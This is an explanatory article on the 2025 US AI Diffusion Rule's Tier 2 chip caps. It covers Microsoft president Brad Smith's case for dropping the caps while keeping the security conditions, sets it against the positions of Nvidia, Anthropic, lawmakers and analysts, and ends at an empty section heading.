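# Brad Smith and Microsoft against the Tier 2 chip caps in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

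## What the AI Diffusion Rule limited, and how the Tier 2 caps worked

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was a US regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips companies could ship to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. BIS published it two days later and gave companies until 15 May to comply. They never had to, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule. Before that announcement, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, asked the new administration to keep the rule's security conditions and drop its numerical limits. The rule set several such limits, which applied differently to different buyers.

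### From China to the whole world

The basic case for controlling chips is that nobody can train a leading AI model without thousands of specialised processors working together for months, and those processors are hard to move unnoticed. The finished model is much easier to steal because it is a file of numbers, called weights, that a thief can copy across a border in seconds.

BIS began with China in October 2022, when it required licences to send the country advanced chips and some of the machines that make them, arguing that Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch citizens. A year later it extended the controls to other countries of concern, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operated. Under those rules, even a small shipment to the wrong buyer was a problem. The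 2025 rule dealt with large shipments to everybody else. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, then made exceptions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons. One was diversion, in which legally exported chips end up with a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the existing controls. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where chips were going and who would use them.

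The other reason was geographic. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release that accompanied the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described the rule's purpose as ensuring that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". On this view, the location of the largest chip clusters matters even if nobody smuggles anything out of them.

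The two reasons support different measures. If the worry is smuggling, the natural remedy is to vet buyers and inspect data centres. A cap helps a little, since there are fewer chips to steal, but it also restricts buyers who would never divert any. Capping a trustworthy buyer makes much more sense if the aim is to keep the biggest clusters at home.

BIS also recognised that the limits had drawbacks. It wrote that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and that people outside the United States would not get the full benefit of AI unless vetted companies there could obtain large numbers of chips. Much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to address these concerns while still limiting exports. On the day of the rule's release, the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranked it among the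 Biden administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policy.

### Three groups of countries

Commentators describe the rule as having three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose partners whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based in Tier 1 could generally buy the best chips without a licence once they had certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent an outsider enough computing power to train a frontier model.

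Tier 3 consisted of the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau. The rule left the chip controls on them unchanged, so BIS would still presume that it should refuse a licence.

All other countries were in Tier 2. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Smith named nine of them as American friends: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia was also in Tier 2. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that Malaysia had been on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. A Tier 2 government could improve its terms, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that the rule offered no path to Tier 1.

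Sources disagree on how many countries were in Tier 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* gives approximately 120, while Zipp (2025), in *The Final Countdown*, gives around 150. BIS defined the tier as every destination not in the other two, so the total probably depends on how one counts territories and very small states.

BIS determined a buyer's tier by looking at both the buyer's address and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. For example, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that the rule would treat Volvo as Chinese because its majority owner is the Chinese company Geely, even though the carmaker is Swedish and Sweden was in Tier 1.

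### The country cap

BIS measured computing power rather than the number of chips, using a unit called total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, has a TPP of about 15,800. There were four ways to bring advanced chips into a Tier 2 country.

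| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Counted against the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | Any buyer without a Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100-equivalents) | No |
| Ordinary licence | Any buyer without a Tier 3 parent | Whatever remained of the country's 790 million TPP (about 50,000) | Yes |
| National validated end user | Approved company based outside Tier 3 | 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 (about 40,000 to 320,000) | No |
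| Universal validated end user | Approved company based in Tier 1 | 25% of its computing power outside Tier 1, and 7% in any one country there | No |

The small-order exception was for buyers with no plan to train a leading model. They needed no licence, but the exporter had to ship to them directly, not through a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's certificate that it was within the annual limit. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

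A larger buyer without approved status had to apply for a licence, and here the country cap came in. For 2025 through 2027, each Tier 2 country had an allowance of 790 million TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

TrendForce, reporting calculations by CSIS, gives the more exact figure of 49,901. BIS would presume approval until the licences for a country added up to its allowance, and would then refuse further applications. Each application needed a purchase order or a similar firm contract, so companies could not reserve part of the allowance for plans they might not carry out. The allowance capped the total installed over the three years rather than the number each year. Chips that a country had received before 2025 did not count, nor did chips that later broke down or left the country.

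A government could as much as double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given these assurances was empty. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) included leverage for deals between governments among the aims the rule tried to balance, and the doubled cap was an obvious thing to offer in such deals.

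Because the cap limited total computing power, it allowed fewer chips as each new generation became more powerful. The allowance would cover 25,000 later chips with a TPP of 31,600, twice the H100's, or 12,500 with a TPP of 63,200. It would have covered about 165,000 older chips with a TPP of 4,800, the score at which the rule applied to any chip regardless of design. Rhodium Group noted that weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count toward the cap at all.

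A country with 25,000 of the faster chips could do as much work as one with 50,000 H100s, so having fewer chips did not mean having less computing power. But companies elsewhere kept buying more and faster chips, so a fixed allowance would be a shrinking share of what it took to compete. BIS set no figures beyond 2027 and promised to review the allocations every year.

### Approved companies

The country cap didn't cover every chip sent to a country, because BIS exempted approved companies, called validated end users. BIS vets these companies in advance, and they can then receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule created two kinds of validated end user.

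Companies from any country outside Tier 3 could become national validated end users, but they needed separate approval for each country in which they wanted to build. An approved company could install about 40,000 H100-equivalents in a country in the first quarter of 2025, about 100,000 by the end of that year, and about 320,000 in 2027. BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and set the limits about twelve months, or one generation, behind that. The ordinary country cap did not change over the period, so by 2027 one approved company could hold more than six times the host country's cap. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance.

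BIS wanted serious buyers to take this route and wrote that the country allocations would encourage them to qualify. It is less clear how easily they could have qualified, because two passages of the rule differ. Under one, the US government might seek assurances from the host government before BIS approved a company. Under the other, an arrangement between the two governments was a condition of eligibility. If officials had followed the second, a company in a country without such an arrangement would have stayed under the country cap however good its security was.

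Universal validated end user status was meant for the big American cloud companies, including Microsoft, and was open only to companies based in Tier 1. One approval allowed a company to build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before the first chips went to a new site. The company faced percentage limits on where it put its computing power, rather than a fixed quantity, and the total counted controlled chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. No more than 25% of the total could be outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% could be in any single country outside Tier 1. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its total there.

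A hypothetical American company with universal status and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could hold at most 250,000 outside Tier 1, and at most 70,000 (7%) in any one Tier 2 country. It could reach that 7% limit in Poland and two other countries and still have room for 40,000 in a fourth.

Those 70,000 chips in Poland would exceed the country's entire ordinary allowance of about 50,000 without using any of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that chips exported to universal validated end users would not count against country allocations. Any company with more than about 714,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the ordinary allowance this way, and a second or third American company could do the same in the same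 country. Rhodium Group therefore described partnership with a vetted cloud provider as a way for Tier 2 countries to get around the cap.

The percentages still limited a company that wanted to grow quickly in one country. Once it had 7% of its chips there, it could add seven more only if it added 93 elsewhere. A small company reached the limit with fewer chips than a large one. If it had 100,000 H100-equivalents in total, it could put only 7,000 in Poland.

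### The security conditions

In return for their status, both kinds of approved company accepted a long list of conditions, which Smith calls the rule's "qualitative" provisions. The largest group covered data centres, which had to meet the controls of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard security baseline for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The core server areas could have no windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time.

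An approved company also could not have ties to the military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country, and it had to report investments from such countries above a low threshold. It had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Tier 3 companies from its supply chain. It had to vet anyone before giving them unescorted access to a data centre, and exclude people who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service.

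To catch diversion, BIS required companies to track chips in transit, report any theft or loss within 30 days, and submit an inventory of chips by facility twice a year. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the authorised country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers. BIS could inspect records and facilities, and revoke a company's status if it broke the terms. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main requirements on data-centre security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, a later deadline than for the rest of the rule.

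The rule also limited how approved companies could use their chips. Without permission from BIS, an approved company could not train a frontier model in a Tier 2 country, or rent out computing power for a company based there to train one. It could run finished models for customers there, which is most of what a commercial cloud region does. The rule defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It separately required a licence to export the weights of such models, unless their developers had published them or an openly available model was at least as capable.

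Smith accepted these conditions but objected to the 25% and 7% limits, which applied even to companies that met every condition.

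## Microsoft's position: keep the security conditions, remove the caps

Microsoft objected to the rule before BIS published it. Dangor (2025), citing the *New York Times* in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*, reported that Microsoft had unsuccessfully lobbied against it alongside Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Smith made the case publicly in a 27 February 2025 post on the company's blog. Nover, in *Did Biden’s chip rules go too far?*, described Microsoft as joining "a growing revolt" among technology companies.

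Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a similar argument a few hours later, saying that if American companies didn't supply these countries with chips, somebody else would. It also reported that the Trump administration was drawing up tougher chip controls, so Smith couldn't assume officials would welcome a request to loosen some. He presented the request as a way to carry out Trump's own policies. He opened his post by praising Vice President JD Vance's recent speech in Paris, and wrote that the rule undermined two of the administration's priorities, American leadership in AI and a smaller trade deficit.

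### The argument in February

Smith's argument starts from customers' expectations about future supply, which may matter more to them than what they can buy now. A hospital system or a ministry that moves its work onto a company's cloud will depend on that company for years. In Microsoft's post, Smith called customers' confidence in future supply essential to a business's success. He wrote that Tier 2 status was undermining this confidence because customers feared that a shortage of American technology would hold back their economies.

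Worried customers would then look for other suppliers, and Smith thought it "obvious" that they would end up with Chinese ones. He compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G mobile networks a decade earlier. The comparison implies a lasting loss, because a country that has built its networks around one supplier's equipment finds it expensive to change. The United States would therefore lose later orders along with the first one.

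Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. Finally, Smith wrote that the company could keep investing on this scale only if it also sold services abroad. That requires foreign data centres, because users get faster responses from a data centre nearby. Microsoft also buys American goods for these sites. Smith gave the example of workers in Indiana who make electrical generators for its data centres in Poland.

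The first of these steps is plausible even without much evidence, because any buyer who knows about a cap has a reason to plan for it. The step to China is harder to accept, because it requires China to have something comparable to sell. The security news site teiss noted in its report on the post that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, had struggled to match Nvidia's best chips, although analysts thought that the cheap models of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek might give China an opening. A customer short of American chips could also wait, make do with fewer, or rent computing power from a data centre in a Tier 1 country. Smith's point about response times is a partial answer to the rental option. He gave no estimate of how much revenue the caps put at risk, so readers can't tell from the post whether Microsoft would have cut its American investment by a lot or hardly at all.

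### What Smith would keep and what he would remove

Smith wanted advanced chips to go only to certified, secure data centres. He wanted to keep the strict requirements on the companies that run them, both to prevent diversion and to stop adversaries from using advanced AI services. Without limits on who can use those services, a Chinese company could rent access to the chips instead of smuggling them. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so that it could approve companies faster and do more to catch diversion.

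Smith wanted the administration to remove the quantitative caps and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier. He also asked for a simpler rule, complaining that this one filled 41 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

Under this version, a Polish or Indian buyer's access to chips would depend on how well it protected them, and its country would no longer have a cap. This would keep most of the rule's protection against smuggling but give up much of its aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States or close allies. Smith's only response on that point was that the "solid majority" of Microsoft's computing power would stay in the United States anyway. That was only Microsoft's plan, which it could change, and it didn't cover other companies.

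It is unclear how much of the rule's geographic aim Smith would have abandoned. He wanted to keep "AI use restrictions that protect national security", but did not say whether these included the ban on training frontier models in Tier 2 countries without permission. If the ban had stayed, companies could have built clusters of any size in those countries and used them mainly to run finished models.

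Smith's position on the caps also became slightly less clear. The February post called for their removal without exceptions. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record of the Senate Commerce Committee hearing at which he testified on 8 May, includes a later written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell in which he objected to the tiers and to "certain" quantitative restrictions "absent a universal license". He didn't explain the phrase. Perhaps Microsoft could have accepted limits on countries if one licence let an approved company build wherever it liked, which is close to universal validated end user status without the percentages. The evidence for this reading is weak, though, because it rests on part of one sentence and the testimony itself asked for the caps to be removed.

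### The testimony in May

By the time of the hearing, the administration had said it planned to rescind the rule, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that BIS had promised "a much simpler rule" in its place. Smith was therefore arguing mostly about what should replace it.

In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race*, Smith repeated the request to drop the caps and keep the security standards, but he emphasized timing more than he had in February. He wrote that "the fastest first mover" would probably win the contest between the United States and China to spread their technology abroad, because of network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. For instance, if many programmers already write software for one company's chips, a new buyer of those chips has more software to choose from, and each new buyer gives programmers another potential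 customer.

Smith told the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, that the most important factor in the AI race was whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. He pointed out that 18% of the world's people live in China and 4% in the United States, leaving 78% elsewhere.

If he was right about timing, the caps were more harmful than the February argument implied. A company waiting for BIS to raise an allowance at a yearly review could make up the lost sales later, but not if a competitor had already become the standard supplier.

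The same reasoning counts against slow approvals, including approvals under the security conditions that Smith wanted to keep. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) noted that the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all had to approve a validated end user. Removing the caps would not have made that process faster. Smith's proposal addressed this problem by asking for more resources at Commerce.

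Smith cited telecoms as evidence that early adoption lasts. American and European companies, including Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia, built the early equipment and set the international standards. Huawei then invested in its own products, and the Chinese government subsidised their sale, especially in developing countries. Huawei's products became the backbone of many national networks, and by 2020 the first Trump administration was dealing with the security consequences.

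This history supports part of his argument, since Huawei equipment was hard to remove once it was in a country's network. But the companies that moved first in Smith's account were the Western ones, and they lost much of the market anyway. The example fits only if "first mover" means the first company to equip a particular country, whoever invented the technology. Smith seems to have meant something like this, since he told Cruz that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant".

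Another difference is that Smith attributed Huawei's success to investment and subsidised sales, and mentioned no Western limit on how much equipment a country could buy. The episode shows how a cheaper rival can displace an established supplier, but it doesn't establish the claim at issue, that export limits drive customers to the rival.

Smith saw early signs that China would try the same approach with AI. He wrote that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build local data centres, but he named no country that had accepted. He also doubted that Chinese subsidies could match American private investment. Microsoft was working with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and the investment funds BlackRock and MGX to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure and supply chains. He worried that export limits would stop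 American companies from using this advantage.

### Who gained from the caps

SemiAnalysis had published a very different view of Microsoft's position in January. Patel and colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, meaning it served the companies it was supposed to regulate. They argued that the country cap would restrict local and smaller cloud companies much more than the American giants. A single cluster of about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, costing about $1 billion, would use up a Tier 2 country's whole ordinary allowance. After that, a local company without approved status could place only small orders, while a universal validated end user could keep building. Customers who might have rented from the local company would then have a reason to rent from Microsoft.

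Patel and colleagues also found that the percentage limits left the largest American companies plenty of room. Using their own database of data centres, they estimated that for the next few years each would keep well over half of its computing power in the United States, and comfortably more than the required 75% in Tier 1 countries as a whole. Smith's remark about the "solid majority" of Microsoft's computing power is consistent with this.

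They made an important exception for Malaysia. Microsoft's planned investments there would bring it "right up against the line", presumably the 7% limit for one country, so Microsoft could not take over much of the business local companies would lose. Oracle was far over the limits. Malaysia is not among the nine countries Smith named as affected friends, although he did not present the list as complete.

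The finding that most limits did not yet bind weakens Smith's argument less than it may seem to, because a limit can affect a sale before anyone reaches it. Suppose an American company has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, of which 50,000 (5%) are in Poland. A Polish customer wants to know whether the company could add 40,000 more over the next three years. That would bring the Polish total to 90,000, and to keep this within 7% the company would need a worldwide total of:

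90,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,286,000

The 40,000 new chips in Poland account for part of the increase, and the company would have to install the other 246,000 or so elsewhere. A fast-growing company might well do this, but its ability to keep its promise to the customer would depend on construction in Virginia or Japan. A customer with a choice of suppliers could reasonably see that as a risk.

The caps could therefore protect Microsoft from local competitors and still restrict its growth. Smith discussed only the second effect, describing the caps as limits on "the ability of American tech companies" to build abroad. Removing the country cap as well as the percentages would have taken away some of that protection, which suggests Smith was not simply trying to keep the rule's advantages for Microsoft.

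Keeping the security conditions, however, would have suited Microsoft well. Patel and colleagues counted 19 separate requirements for approved companies, and a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and guards over more data centres than a small one can. Smith told the Senate in another written answer that Microsoft's commercial cloud was already authorised at FedRAMP High, the security baseline the rule required. Each foreign site might still have needed work, but Microsoft would have started well ahead of a new Malaysian or Indian competitor.

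The sources don't establish why Microsoft took its position. The reported lobbying before publication makes it hard to believe that the company wrote the rule to its own advantage, and Patel and colleagues use the word "effectively" to make a claim about the result. The sources do show that Smith's preferred version would have removed the limits on Microsoft's expansion and kept requirements that the company was unusually well placed to meet. That version could also be good policy if strict security is enough to prevent diversion.

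### The evidence that customers were worried

Smith's case depends on customers in Tier 2 countries doubting American supply, and he offered little evidence that they did. He wrote in a February post that they "now worry", and in his written testimony in May that they "fear restricted access". Neither document names a customer that delayed an order or chose a Chinese supplier, or gives a survey or a figure for lost sales. At the hearing he told Senator Andy Kim that the caps had sent "a message to 120 nations" that they could not necessarily count on the United States. Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a ‘strategic misstep’ in global AI race* (2025) quoted him as saying that Beijing was using the rules to argue that "countries can't rely on the US", again without an example of a government that the argument had persuaded.

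Smith's most specific example is Poland. A week before the post, he was in Warsaw with Prime Minister Donald Tusk to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centres there. He wrote that the rule left the leaders of partners such as Poland asking why they were in Tier 2 and whether they could go on buying American chips. This is plausible, since Dangor reported that countries facing caps had expressed displeasure when the rule came out. But Microsoft announced the expansion five weeks after BIS published the rule, so the company was still investing in Poland and the Polish government still welcomed the investment. That is compatible with worry about later years, which is all that Smith claimed, but it is not evidence that a customer was turning away.

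Other witnesses at the hearing made the same prediction. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, said that countries unable to get American technology would choose whatever was available. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, thought they would accept something worse rather than have nothing. Both companies sell such technology, and neither executive described a lost customer in those exchanges.

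In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* that politicians from across Europe's political spectrum took this as a warning about depending on American technology, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson in relying too much on a few providers. Smith defended the government's decision to act and thought critics were wrong to see it as aimed at foreigners. But he returned to his 2025 argument, saying that people would not buy American services without "continuity of supply".

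The withdrawal was much harsher than a cap, since customers lost a product they were already using. But it shows that doubts about American supply can change what foreign governments say they want. According to Nolan, they wanted "sovereign AI", meaning models and infrastructure under their own control, whereas Smith had predicted in 2025 that they would turn to China.

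## Nvidia's opposition and the case for strict limits

Nvidia wanted to get rid of the whole rule, including the security conditions that Smith accepted. In a statement Nvidia published the day the rule was released, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, argued that the rule covered technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware" and would do nothing for American security. He also accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes", which he thought would weaken the competition that had put American companies ahead. Like Smith, he complained about the rule's length, and he also objected that officials had drafted it in secret and without proper legislative review.

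The point about gaming PCs is weak because BIS was worried about very large clusters, and the rule exempted small orders. Finkle also didn't mention smuggling, so he gave no reason to think the security conditions would fail to reduce it. His argument about competition is stronger and close to Smith's.

The two companies may have taken different positions because they sell different things. Strict conditions would have burdened smaller cloud companies most. Those companies compete with Microsoft but buy chips from Nvidia, so Nvidia had little to gain from making it harder for them to qualify.

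Nvidia also sought permission to sell to China. This was a separate dispute because the AI Diffusion Rule left the controls on China unchanged. Feith (2026) told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it in July and approved the stronger H200 in December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the H200 decision. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him as saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". But Beijing restricted H200 imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November,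 did not explain why sales stopped.

### Why supporters wanted numerical limits

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a detailed case for the caps in Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it sent to BIS two weeks before the administration abandoned the rule. It argued that a model's performance depends on its size, its data and the computing power that goes into training it, so a country with much less computing power will fall behind. It cited an estimate that American labs had multiplied their training compute by five each year since late 2021, while Chinese labs had managed only a factor of three. If those rates continued for three years, the ratio between the two would grow by:

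(5 ÷ 3)³ ≈ 4.6

Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027, so it thought even a short delay to the controls could be harmful. That explains the controls on China but does not by itself justify a cap on Poland or India. For the cap, Anthropic argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build everything they wanted both in the United States and abroad. Some foreign governments were offering large investments and plentiful energy to attract the biggest data centres. Anthropic warned that without limits, the United States could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years, as it already did on foreign factories for solar panels and batteries.

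This is the best argument for the caps because no security condition addresses it. A perfectly guarded data centre in Malaysia still uses chips that could have gone to Virginia. But the argument depends on the shortage. If manufacturers can make enough chips for both places and the American site can get enough power, a cluster abroad need not displace one at home. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it needs a lot of computing power and limits on foreign buyers would leave more for American ones.

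Supporters also defended the caps on security grounds. BIS can apply a cap mainly by adding up the licences it has granted, whereas an inspector checking that chips are still in a foreign data centre needs access to the building and usually some help from the host government. A cap also limits the damage when inspections fail. If smugglers took 10% of the chips in a country, they would get 5,000 from a stock of 50,000 but 30,000 from a stock of 300,000. This reasoning applied mostly to buyers without approved status, since approved companies could go well beyond the country cap.

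The same goes for renting chips. As Feith pointed out, when a Chinese company rents chips abroad, China gets most of the benefit even though the chips never enter the country. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia was checking press reports that Chinese engineers were using Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres to build AI models. A cap would not stop such rentals, but it would limit the computing power available to rent.

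Even Anthropic wanted some changes to the caps. Its public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), proposed letting Tier 2 countries obtain more chips if they had secure data centres and signed agreements to prevent smuggling. It also proposed lowering the threshold for small orders without a licence, which allowed purchases of roughly $40 million, and giving BIS more money for enforcement.

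The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested a different use for caps. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that importing countries, including allies, uphold American controls or face strict import limits. Limits would then penalize countries that failed to cooperate, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule imposed them on nearly all of Tier 2 from the start.

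### The China hawks disagreed

Some politicians wanted to keep advanced chips from China without rationing them elsewhere. In January 2025, shortly before the rule came out, Axios reported on a letter to the Commerce Department from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat. They asked for "clear redlines" for other countries, such as denying advanced American chips to any country that housed a Chinese military base.

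For some countries, that would have been much harsher than a cap, but it would not by itself have limited a country like Poland. The two lawmakers also had serious concerns about Washington's approval of chips for Microsoft's work with G42 in the United Arab Emirates. But they saw foreign demand for American technology as a chance to draw companies and countries away from Beijing, a view close to Smith's.

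In April, seven Republican senators, including Pete Ricketts, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. Freifeld reports in *US lawmakers urge White House to ditch Biden’s AI chip rule* that they agreed the United States had "rightly restricted" sales to China, but objected to "arbitrary purchase limits" on second-tier countries and to Israel's inclusion among them. They predicted that buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes, and thought the government would struggle to enforce the restrictions. If they were right about enforcement, the caps would have limited honest buyers without doing much to stop smugglers.

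Two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, made a similar request later that month. In a letter (Rep. McCormick's office, 2025), they asked BIS to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change its structure, and made the same comparison with 5G as Smith. They added that lost foreign sales would leave American chipmakers with less money to develop their next products.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to keep more of the rule. By July the administration had dropped it without a replacement. The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule* reported that they asked for a new rule that would keep most of the infrastructure for leading models in the United States and set strong security requirements for data centres abroad. Smith supported the security requirements but not a legal requirement to keep most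 of the infrastructure in the United States. The government could do both without capping chip exports to each Tier 2 country, for example by still requiring American companies to hold at least half of their computing power at home.

Some security analysts also shared the rule's aims but disliked its method. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, wanted the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with somewhat less powerful computing available to partners elsewhere. She preferred partnerships to heavy restrictions, which she thought could alienate allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers.

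In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed numerical limits on China itself. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), he wanted to sell China only chips marginally better than those it could mass-produce, and to hold its total computing power to 10% of America's. The way the administration dropped the rule had left a gap in the checks chipmakers must run on their customers, and a year after his proposal he wrote to BIS about it. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) quotes him calling the decision not to enforce the rule "an important action", because the rule had put exports to allies at risk. Feith, who had worked on technology and China at the National Security Council, also thought the administration had "some good reasons" to stop enforcing it, but he urged Congress to restrict remote access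 and act against smuggling.

| Position | Tier 2 caps | Security conditions | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Remove | Keep, but simplify | Prevent diversion and adversaries' use of advanced AI services |
| Nvidia | Remove | Endorsed none of the rule | Sought permission to sell the H20 and H200 |
| Supporters of the caps, such as Anthropic | Keep, with more chips for countries that sign agreements | Keep and strengthen | Block; supported the April 2025 H20 ban |
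| Hawks who opposed the rule, such as Moolenaar and Feith | Drop | Wanted strict checks through other rules | Keep tight limits |

### Could China have supplied the buyers?

Smith and the Republican critics predicted that buyers would turn to China. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would have needed spare chips for that to happen on a large scale.

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he expected most of them to stay in China. His figure was probably much too low. In a 2026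 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025, many of them with foreign components.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also estimated 4% for 2026, even though it assumed Huawei would make two million chips. These comparisons use the chips' rated performance, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower because its software is less mature.

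SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It calculated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But a finished AI chip also needs fast memory, and Epoch AI identifies a shortage of it as Huawei's main constraint in 2026.

Huawei's whole output for 2026 would fill the ordinary three-year allowance of about 17 Tier 2 countries:

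880,000 ÷ 50,000 = 17.6

That would leave nothing for China, where Huawei already can't meet demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that the company had recently raised the price of one Ascend chip by 60%. Huawei was exploring markets in Malaysia and Egypt, but that doesn't show it could supply them.

So China could not have replaced American suppliers across Tier 2 in 2025 or 2026, but it could have won a few important customers. If Huawei exported 5% of its 2026 output, it could offer 44,000 H100-equivalents, nearly one country's ordinary allowance. Beijing might accept a shortage at home to win a prominent deal abroad, especially with a government that Washington had just turned away.

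China can also spread its AI without selling chips. Rhodium Group noted that Nebius, a cloud company outside China, was offering DeepSeek's R1 model for only slightly more than DeepSeek charged. DeepSeek had let anyone run R1, which needed relatively little computing power. A country short of American chips would have had more reason to choose such a model.

Huawei's weakness could be used to argue for or against the caps. Supporters could argue that the caps were safe because most buyers had no other supplier. Rhodium Group inferred that one aim of the rule was to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. But if the United States has only a few years without serious competition, it could also use that time to sell as much as possible. The caps limited those sales, except where approved companies could make up for them.

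### How much diversion ran through Tier 2?

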